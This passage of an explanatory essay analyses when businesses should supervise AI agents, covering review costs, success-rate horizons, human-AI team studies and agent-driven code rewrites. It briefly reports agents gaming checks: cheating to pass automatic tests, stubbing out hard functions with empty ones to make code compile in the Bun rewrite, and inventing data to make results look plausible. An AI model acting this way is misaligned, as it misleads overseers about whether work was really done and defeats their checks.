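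How reliable the agent must be depends on what a failure would cost. If wrong prices would cost the shop $10,000, the agent would have to be 99.7% reliable before the shop could save money by dropping the check. If an undetected failure costs less than redoing the job, as it might with a clumsy product description, the shop shouldn't pay for a check and a redo.

### When the check misses failures

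Real reviewers miss things. If the check catches only a share *c* of failures, each failure costs *cH* + (1 − *c*)*L* on average, because the shop pays for a redo when the reviewer notices and takes the full loss otherwise. With a $30 check, the break-even points become:

| Share of failures caught | Supervision beats a person above | Agent alone beats supervision above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.5% | 96.25% |
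| 80% | 54.2% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

If the reviewer misses some failures, the success rate at which the shop should stop checking the agent's work changes only slightly. The success rate at which it should start using the agent rises much more, because an unreliable agent produces many failures for the reviewer to miss. With a perfect reviewer, an agent that fails four times in five is still slightly cheaper than the freelancer. With a reviewer who misses one failure in five, the agent has to succeed more than half the time to be cheaper.

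Reviewers also reject good work. Suppose the agent is 95% reliable and the employee catches every failure but also sends back one correct price list in ten. Supervision then costs $64 instead of $45, which is more than the $55 for the agent alone.

The freelancer may make mistakes too. If 5% of the freelancer's price lists contain an error that costs $1,000, the average cost of using the freelancer, including errors, is $250, and the agent alone needs to be only 75.5% reliable to cost less. Experiments are needed to measure how reliable real reviewers and freelancers are, but assuming they are perfect makes agents look worse than they are.

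### Why long jobs fail

High reliability is hard to reach on a long job because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time. If the price update took 100 steps, this agent would cost $162 on average with the check and $639 without it. To complete 96.25% of 100-step jobs, it could fail on only about one step in 2,600.

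This calculation assumes that agents never recover from a mistake. An agent that fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes would in effect get each step right 99.9% of the time, which would raise its success rate on the whole job to about 90%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to METR's time horizons. It proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by the agent's 50% horizon, which is therefore its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

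Under this model, the horizon for any success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does.

If an agent's failure rate is constant, its 80% horizon should be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR measured a somewhat larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a gap of about four times. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data were. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models' 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

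In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the constant failure rate for a more flexible curve, the Weibull. It gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*), where *λ* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The best-fitting *k* was around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* means a higher chance of success on very long tasks but a lower chance on short ones.

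The difference is large at the success rates that matter to a buyer. Here is what the two models imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the working week that the best recent models have reached:

| Required chance of success | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 96.25% | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

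So if 96.25% is the break-even point, the shop could leave this agent alone with two hours' worth of work or 20 minutes' worth, depending on which curve is right. (A longer job would also have different costs, and so a different break-even point.) METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". These figures also come from tidy benchmark tasks. For research inside OpenAI and Google, Naam estimated 80% horizons of only minutes.

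METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. If they do, and if the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months continues, the 99% horizon will trail the 50% horizon by just under two years with a constant failure rate, or about three years with the falling one. Both lags are shorter than Ord's original four years, but they assume that a very fast trend will last.

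### Does an agent get safer as it goes along?

If an agent's failures happen mostly at the start of a task, a manager should check its plan early and can check its work less often after that. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that we can't tell from time-horizon curves whether failures follow this pattern.

Suppose half the shop's jobs are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's failure rate on each job stays constant over time. But it soon fails on most of the hard jobs, so the jobs still going well after a few hours are mostly easy, and the average failure rate among them is lower. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

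Repeated runs of the same task help show whether an agent consistently fails certain tasks or fails at random. Suppose an agent succeeds at half the tasks of some length. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is 50% if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, but 25% if it has a 50% chance on every attempt at every task. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results counted against a constant or falling rate. The results for the newer data depend on how METR obtained the human times, and all the results rest on assumptions that the data can't test, such as that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer.

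For a buyer, the differences between tasks may be the more useful finding. Zhao cites an analysis by Fithian and a colleague in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, whereas about 60% would if runs were independent. An agent that fails at a job will therefore often fail again on a second attempt, which makes retrying less useful.

### Paying for review and rework

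OpenAI's GDPval compares AI's work with experts' work on tasks from 44 occupations. In their survey of research on what agents cost and achieve, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) include review and rework among the costs that GDPval covers.

Leaving those costs out can make an agent look much cheaper than it is. Suppose the shop's agent produces a price list as good as the freelancer's half the time. The agent's $5 fee is a fortieth of the freelancer's $200, but the average cost rises to $135 once the shop pays for checking the work and redoing the failures, so it saves about a third. Work as good as an expert's also isn't quite the same as acceptable work. A client might accept something slightly worse than an expert's work, and some experts' work isn't good enough.

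*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the best choice can change with the value of the job. The researchers, who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, took 322 simple, fixed-price jobs from the site and had experienced freelancers write 5 to 20 requirements for each. An agent completed a job only if it met all the important requirements. If it failed, a freelancer explained what was wrong and the agent tried again. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate from 39.8% to 51.2%, and GPT-5's from 19.6% to 33.5%.

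If a job is worth *V* when it succeeds, a method with success rate *s* and cost *c* has an expected net value of *sV* − *c*. The more expensive of two methods is worth using when *V* is greater than the difference in their costs divided by the difference in their success rates. Suppose Claude costs $1 alone and $11 with a round of feedback, while a freelancer costs $100 and succeeds 95% of the time. With Claude's success rates from the study, the shop should use Claude alone for jobs worth less than about $88, add feedback for jobs worth up to about $203, and hire the freelancer for jobs worth more.

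Yi and colleagues found the same order in a simulation based on their data, though the thresholds depend on the models and the price of labour. The simulation assumes that a failed job has no value but does no damage. If failures do damage, as wrong prices do, using the agent alone becomes less attractive. The study didn't give the agents a second attempt without feedback, so some of the improvement after feedback may have come from trying again. The AI models tested are more than a year old, and a better agent would raise the job value at which hiring a freelancer makes sense.

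### Checking only the doubtful jobs

The shop can also check only some jobs. With the original figures, a check is worth paying for whenever the chance of failure on that job is above *v*/(*L* − *H*), or 3.75%. Suppose the agent is 99% reliable on four-fifths of its jobs and 60% reliable on the rest. Checking everything costs an average of $53 a job, and checking nothing costs $93. Checking only the less reliable fifth costs $35, provided the shop can tell which jobs those are.

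One way to decide which answers a person should check is to use the agent's own confidence. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 750 medical audits. In each audit, an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and gives its level of confidence in the answer. Answers above a chosen level stand, and a clinician reviews the rest. The researchers chose the level for each of 16 AI systems using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

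Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%. But to meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better. The study's figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed answers were right, compared with about 78% for GPT-5.4.

Comparing systems at a single target can mislead, because some report only a few confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used just five, and the only setting that met the target sent every case to a clinician. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax M3 and a better confidence signal, but needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest available setting overshot the target.

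The study also assumed, rather than measured, that clinicians would get 90% of reviewed cases right, so no system could exceed 90% reliability, however much review it had. At a reliability target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of its cases to a clinician. If the assumption is realistic, reviewers may limit quality as much as agents do in demanding work of this kind.

A second AI system can also do some of the sorting. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied a workflow in which one AI answers questions about financial reports, another scores the answers, and the first can revise those that score badly. The company must set a passing score and a limit on attempts. Lowering the passing score or allowing more attempts will let more answers through, but the additional answers may not be good.

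In Cho and Sun's method, experts first judge a batch of the answers the workflow would have released. A statistical test then approves only settings that keep errors below a chosen limit, here 5% of released answers. As the experts judged more answers, the share of questions the AI could handle without review rose from 2.5% to 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

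So the method worked, but experts still had to deal with three-quarters of the questions. Showing that an agent is reliable enough to run unsupervised also takes a fair amount of evidence. For the shop to be 95% confident that its agent is more than 96.25% reliable, it would need 79 successes in a row. At $30 a check, that would cost $2,370, which is reasonable if the shop has hundreds of refund requests a day. For the monthly price update, 79 checks would take more than six years, and the shop would surely have changed the agent by then. Rare jobs may therefore need supervision for longer, even if the agent is already reliable enough to do them without it.

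### What if doing gets cheaper faster than checking?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect supervision to become less economical. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task will keep falling as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. More and more work would then be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. They note that the first popular AI products produced output that people can check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. An agent's work on a long task can take much longer to check.

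Cheaper agents could make checks more expensive, though they don't directly reduce the value of a check, because the cost of a run cancels out when comparing checked and unchecked work. If the shop gives its agent 50 times as many jobs and only one employee understands the carriers' contracts, that employee's time becomes scarce. If the cost of a check then rises from $30 to $150, an agent that is 90% reliable costs $175 with the check and $105 without it, so the shop should drop the check even though the agent hasn't improved. Catalini and colleagues also worry that companies will run short of good reviewers, because people learn to judge work by doing the junior jobs that AI is taking over.

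Their argument is stronger when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose that of the $1,000 lost through wrong prices, $600 falls on customers who overpay and never find out. The shop counts only its own $400, so its break-even point falls from 96.25% to 85%. With a $30 check and a 90% reliable agent, the shop pays $55 if it checks and $45 if it doesn't, so it skips the check. Including the customers' losses, skipping the check costs $105. Liability rules that made the shop pay the full cost would restore its reason to check, and Catalini and colleagues recommend such rules.

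The strength of the argument depends on whether AI can do much of the checking. Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two systems tend to have the same blind spots. This problem is serious but not necessarily decisive. Suppose an AI check costs $1 and the agent is 90% reliable. If the check catches 70% of failures, the average cost is $50, slightly less than with a perfect $30 human check. If it catches only 30% because of shared blind spots, the average cost is $82, much more than with the human check but still less than with no check. The main danger is that the shop believes its AI check catches 70% of failures when it actually catches 30%.

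Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output suggests that their blind spots overlap. Cho and Sun's uncalibrated rules also failed, even though the AI verifier gave the answers consistently high scores. But the same verifier was useful once experts had judged a sample of its decisions. The amount of human checking then depends more on how many kinds of job there are than on how many jobs the agent does, at least until the company changes the model, since Cho and Sun's guarantee holds only if both AI systems stay the same.

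In programming, automatic tests already do much of the checking for very little money, but Cho and Sun note that passing many tests doesn't show that code works in cases nobody tested. Catalini and colleagues seem too pessimistic about work that comes with a good test, or that repeats often enough for experts to calibrate an AI check. They are more convincing about one-off decisions such as a two-year carrier contract, where there is no test and no batch of past decisions for experts to judge.

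### When an agent passes the test by cheating

An agent can also sometimes pass automatic checks without doing the job, so METR has several people review any suspicious run before settling the agent's scores.

Suppose 97% of the agent's price updates pass the shop's automatic test. That is above the break-even point, so the manager stops paying for the human check and expects an average cost of $35. If the agent cheated on 4% of the updates, and every cheat passed the test, the prices would be right at most 93% of the time. The agent alone would then cost at least $75, compared with about $49 with the human check. Even if the agent cheated on 1% of the updates, its true reliability would be at most 96%, just below break-even.

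An agent that updates prices may have little opportunity to cheat, but the manager can't tell from its pass rate whether it does. The manager could have the employee check a random sample of the agent's work, including jobs that passed the test, against the carriers' price lists. If the agent is actually right 93% of the time, checking 50 jobs gives about a 97% chance of finding at least one failure.

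## Do people working with AI outperform AI working alone?

Paying someone to check an agent's work makes sense only if that person improves the result. A reviewer can also make the result worse by overruling the agent when it is right. To find out which happens, researchers have to measure how well the person performs alone, how well the AI performs alone, and how well they perform together. If researchers don't test the AI alone, they can show that people do better with AI, but not that people improve on what the AI would do by itself.

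### The rise and fall of human-computer chess teams

Chess players were among the first to try working with AI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but the computer-assisted match ended 3–3. He thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

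In 2005 an online chess tournament let people and computers enter in any combination. Teams of people with ordinary computers did better than Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. They beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at choosing which positions the machines should examine and comparing the answers.

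That advantage seems to have disappeared during the 2010s. The best chess programs are now so much stronger than people that overruling them is usually a mistake. Correspondence chess still allows players to use computers and take days over a move, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. That may partly be because chess is a draw when both sides play well, which would leave a person nothing to add.

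In chess, though, everything relevant is on the board. The online shop's manager may know things that aren't in any file, such as that a carrier's best driver is about to retire. So chess shows that people can stop adding value to an AI's work, but it may be a poor guide to when that happens in other fields.

### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early collection of three-way comparisons. This meta-analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combines 370 measured effects using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

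People with AI did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average *g* of −0.23. (That comparison is slightly harsh on the teams, because picking the better performer after seeing the results tends to pick the luckier one.)

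The average hides a large difference. When the person alone was better than the AI alone, adding the AI produced a gain over both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the person produced a loss, with a *g* of −0.54. One set of experiments in the collection shows both patterns, using the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
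|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. For example, people did little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

The results also depended on the type of task. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but did better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain for creation tasks could easily be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 effects, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. A possible reason for the difference is that creative work includes a lot of routine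 filling-in, which people can leave to the AI while they supply the idea.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. These systems are tool AI, so the result is mainly evidence about how useful AI is as an adviser. Only three experiments divided the job between the person and the AI in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but with so few experiments, this could be chance.

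### Has generative AI changed the answer?

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The update covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the original. It includes 1,955 effects from 420 papers. AI agents did most of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked small samples of their work.

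People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The second gap looks larger than the −0.23 found in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. It is also based on only 171 of the effects, because most of the studies didn't test the AI alone.

This time, dividing the work between the person and the AI coincided with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. That supports having a person do certain steps rather than review everything. But this is only an association, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

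Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments understate how well human–AI teams can perform. They reviewed the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that a typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave that feedback. Participants therefore had much less chance to learn the AI's typical mistakes than an employee who checks an agent's work for a year.

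In studies that showed people the AI's explanations but gave no feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). In studies that provided both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (0.30), though the margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. If feedback is the reason, checking should work best on jobs like the shop's price updates, where customers soon complain about errors, and worst on two-year contracts.

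### Agents as workmates

Most of this research concerns AI that answers questions. Newer experiments test agents that carry out tasks, but they tend to leave out one of the comparisons.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. Participants didn't learn until afterwards whether their partner was human.

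People working with an agent each made 50% more advertisements than people working with another person. Pairs of people still made about a third more in total, but with twice the labour. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the human-agent teams' text 0.32 points higher and their images 0.14 points lower. The advertisements received about five million views on the social network X, and the two groups' overall results were similar.

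So an agent was a good substitute for a second person in this job. The experiment didn't test a person or an agent working alone, so it can't show what the remaining person added. People who left more of the writing to the agent ended up with better text, but leaving more to it didn't improve the images, so the person probably contributed more to the images.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, tested agents working alone. They gave 16 tasks, such as analysing data and designing a logo, to four agent set-ups, and hired three freelancers for each task. The agents finished at least 88% faster and cost 90% to 96% less than the freelancers, but their work was worse. Some agents invented data to make a result look plausible. Others couldn't read the files they had received, so they found and used different ones.

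The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their activities involved AI. Those who used it for help within their usual way of working were 24.3% faster. Those who handed work over to it were 17.7% slower, mostly because they had to check and fix its output. But the freelancers chose how to use AI, so the tasks or the people may have differed between the groups. The sample was also small, at 48 people, and the agents date from 2025, so newer ones may leave less to fix.

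METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot study published on 30 November 2026, used much newer models. Participants had eight hours of working time to make an AI fine-tuning program run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

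That figure compares two human-AI teams, so it measures how much better the newer model is to work with. It would be the same whether people steered Fable 5 skilfully or mostly waited for it to finish. Comparing either team with people working alone is also getting harder. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more programmers decline to join METR's experiments because they don't want to work without AI.

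### Trusting the AI too little

A person advised by a more accurate AI can do worse than the AI alone if they give its advice too little weight. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has some evidence about a yes-or-no question, receives more from an AI, and decides using a weighted sum of the two.

Suppose the shop's manager can tell whether an order is fraudulent 70% of the time and an AI can tell 85% of the time, using entirely different evidence. In the model, these accuracies correspond to signal strengths of 0.52 and 1.04 on the bell curve. With the best weights, the two independent signals have a joint strength of √(0.52² + 1.04²), or 1.16. That corresponds to an accuracy of 88%, which is better than either alone.

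Kong and colleagues estimated the weights people really use from an experiment called ChatBench, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or from Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points. Even so, they gave its evidence only about 28% of the ideal weight, and GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people using it. Here is what the model implies for the shop's manager at that weight:

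| AI alone | Manager and AI, best weights | Manager and AI, 28% of the best weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77% | 74% |
| 85% | 88% | 83% |
| 95% | 96% | 93% |

With a 70% accurate AI, the manager and the AI together beat either one alone, even though the manager trusts the AI too little. With an 85% accurate AI, the manager's distrust makes the team worse than the AI alone. The middle column, which shows a manager who weighs the evidence perfectly, matters more in the long run. Even that manager adds seven points to the first AI and less than one point to the third. Chess teams followed a similar pattern, with human players adding less as chess programs improved.

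People can also trust an AI more than the evidence warrants. Suppose a manager is right 80% of the time, and an AI that sees only part of the manager's evidence is right 70% of the time. If the manager treats the AI's opinion as new information, he counts the shared evidence twice, and his accuracy drops to about 79%. A little distrust helps in such cases. In ChatBench, the overlap between what people and the AI knew was fairly small, so most of the loss came from distrust. Correcting that distrust would have added about 2.6 points for people using GPT-4o and almost nothing for people using Llama.

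### Trusting it too much, and trying less hard

In other experiments, people were too ready to believe AI. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute asked 416 people to judge an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. People working alone judged 62.5% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.7% when helped by one AI assistant and 64.5% when helped by another.

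Although the totals were similar, assistance had two large effects. It made people more accurate when the AI was right, but it reduced the share of the AI's errors they caught from 36.7% to 20.6%. For the shop's price updates, a reviewer who catches 36.7% of failures is worth $30 a check if the agent is between about 77% and 90% reliable. A reviewer who catches 20.6% is worth that only if the agent is between about 80% and 82% reliable.

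*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3% when people had AI advice, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. The questions were evidently hard, since accuracy was only 27% even without AI, so the size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary work. Still, a reviewer who can say "I'm not sure" is useful to a business, because the manager can then look again.

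These results don't really contradict ChatBench, because the same person can give AI too little weight on average and still believe it in the cases where it is wrong. The person can't tell which cases those are, so advice to trust AI more, or less, will reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Feedback on particular mistakes could reduce both.

Using AI may also make people less willing to think a problem through. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The trials don't show whether the effect lasts, or whether it makes people worse at checking AI's work. If it does, people who supervise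 AI could gradually lose the skill they need to catch its mistakes.

### Knowing what the shop wants

The table above assumes that the manager has evidence the AI lacks. A person who knows only what the AI already knows will add less than the table shows, however careful they are. Developers can give an agent the shop's emails, contracts and sales records, and each addition reduces what only the manager knows. It is harder to give the agent conversations, unrecorded promises and a sense of how much risk the owner will accept.

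People can also improve an AI's work by knowing what they like. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the first version accurate but joyless. The second was a childish game that involved ringing bells, and Mollick had to give more feedback before the result was good. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it hadn't identified any of them itself.

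This is one user's experience, with no comparison group, and Mollick isn't sure whether the model lacked taste or he failed to say what he wanted. The distinction may not matter much to a buyer, because either way a few sentences from a person improved the result a great deal, at a tiny fraction of the cost of doing the work. Newsroom America reported METR's recent finding that models are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which also suggests that people have something to add where quality is a matter of judgement.

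### Checking the work or answering for it

The shop's manager should therefore be most useful early in a job and when a decision depends on preference, such as how a redesigned website should feel or which of three warehouse plans to choose. Reviewing the agent's work is worthwhile when the manager is better than the agent at the task, or at least good at recognizing its failures. If the agent is clearly better and the manager has no additional information, letting the manager make the final decision will probably lower the average quality. Agents are improving quickly, so the shop would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed models.

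Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation. The relevant comparison is then between people with AI and people without it, and in both meta-analyses people with AI did much better. In such cases, a company can have good reason to buy a supervised workflow even if the AI alone would have scored higher.

That kind of demand depends on the rules and on what customers will accept. It could last for decades in medicine or disappear quickly in product description writing. Critics of the usefulness claim could also use it to make a different argument from the usual one, that customers would be buying supervised work because someone is accountable for it, even though it is no better than an autonomous agent's work.

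A manager can be accountable for an agent's work without reading all of it. If the manager has to compensate customers who overpay, they have a reason to choose a reliable agent, cap what it can spend, check a sample of its work and stop it when something looks wrong. Making an employee approve every price list and take the blame for errors is worse, because an employee who caught 20.6% of the errors would be blamed for the about four in five they missed in review.

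## What have agents changed in software development?

Programmers took up agents early. *Agentic Much* (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, for traces of coding agents and estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects were using one by February 2026. Software suits agents because tests can show within minutes whether a change works. Researchers can also study how agents are used in software more easily because sites like GitHub record who changed what and when.

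### How an agent fixes a bug

Suppose the online shop's website charges for delivery twice when an order goes out in two parcels. The manager describes the problem to a coding agent, which searches for the code that calculates the charge and finds that it adds a charge for each parcel. The agent plans to charge once per order instead. It writes a test that places a two-parcel order and expects one charge, and runs it to confirm that it fails. Then it edits the code and runs all the tests. The new test passes but an old one fails, because the refund page also relied on a charge per parcel. The agent corrects the refund page, runs the tests again and submits a pull request, a proposed change that someone can check before merging it into the main program.

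The language model only writes text. A program called the runtime opens and edits files, runs the tests and returns the results to the model. GitHub's *Copilot SDK is now generally available* (2026) lists planning, tool use, file edits and long conversations among the functions of the runtime behind its coding assistant, Copilot.

A change can pass the tests and still be a poor fix. METR reported in a March 2026 note that project maintainers wouldn't merge many of the changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bugs.

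### Two large rewrites

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in a language called Zig. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory, partly because Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand. Rust, another language, automatically prevents many memory mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

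He first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The first full draft produced about 16,000 errors when the agents tried to compile it. They fixed those, then worked on the failing tests until the whole test suite passed.

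Sumner watched the process and changed it when it went wrong, but he didn't approve each step. Early on, the agents interfered with one another's unsaved work, so he restricted the commands they could use. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. The rewrite also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a placeholder number that the agents never replaced, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some users' projects hit that limit, although Bun had passed every test.

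GitHub's rewrite was more gradual. It moved the Copilot runtime from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in AI costs. Toub (2026), the engineer who led it, says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub did it through 128 pull requests, with tests and human review, while continuing to release new versions. No one read all 800,000 lines. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that teammates built some of the connecting software and reviewed the work, although headlines credited one engineer.

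Both accounts come from companies that sell the agents they used, and a company has less reason to publicize a rewrite that failed.

The savings from the rewrites are also easy to overstate. Sumner thinks rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. If each engineer cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), that would come to $600,000, so the agents seem to have saved more than $400,000. But Sumner says the team would never have spent that year on a rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The rewrite was therefore presumably worth less to them than $600,000 and a year without other improvements. Epoch AI likewise treats its own estimates of engineers' time savings as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would build less, or build differently.

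### The advantage of an existing program

Rewriting a program suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. The Bun team had written its tests, which make more than a million checks, in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. Many agents can also translate different files at the same time.

If the shop wants to replace the program that calculates its delivery prices, it can run last year's 50,000 orders through both the old and new programs and investigate every difference. Each comparison takes almost no computing time, so an agent can fail and try again all night. But if the shop wants a new loyalty scheme, it has no old program to compare against, so the manager has to decide what customers should get for their points.

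OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that started with no existing code. Three engineers directing agents produced about a million lines in five months, or roughly 2,200 lines per engineer per day, compared with about 70,000 for the Bun rewrite. The comparison is rough because lines of code are a poor measure of value and OpenAI began with an older model. Still, the thirtyfold gap suggests that work on a new product is unlikely to match the pace of the Bun rewrite.

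### Are ordinary programmers faster?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The result was a good reason not to trust developers' own estimates of their speed-up, but the tools used in the trial are now long out of date.

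Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the trial with 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI than without it, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both results are also consistent with no effect. The true speed-up was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

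Company records avoid some of these problems. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output rose 2.31-fold on the company's own measure. The researchers' main measure, which counted pull requests opened per active developer whether or not they were merged, rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

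AI probably didn't cause all of that. The researchers cautiously estimated a 1.46-fold increase by comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Some other methods gave smaller effects. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

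The increase was about 44% in code repositories the company had started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. This difference may help explain METR's first result, since the developers in that study worked on mature projects.

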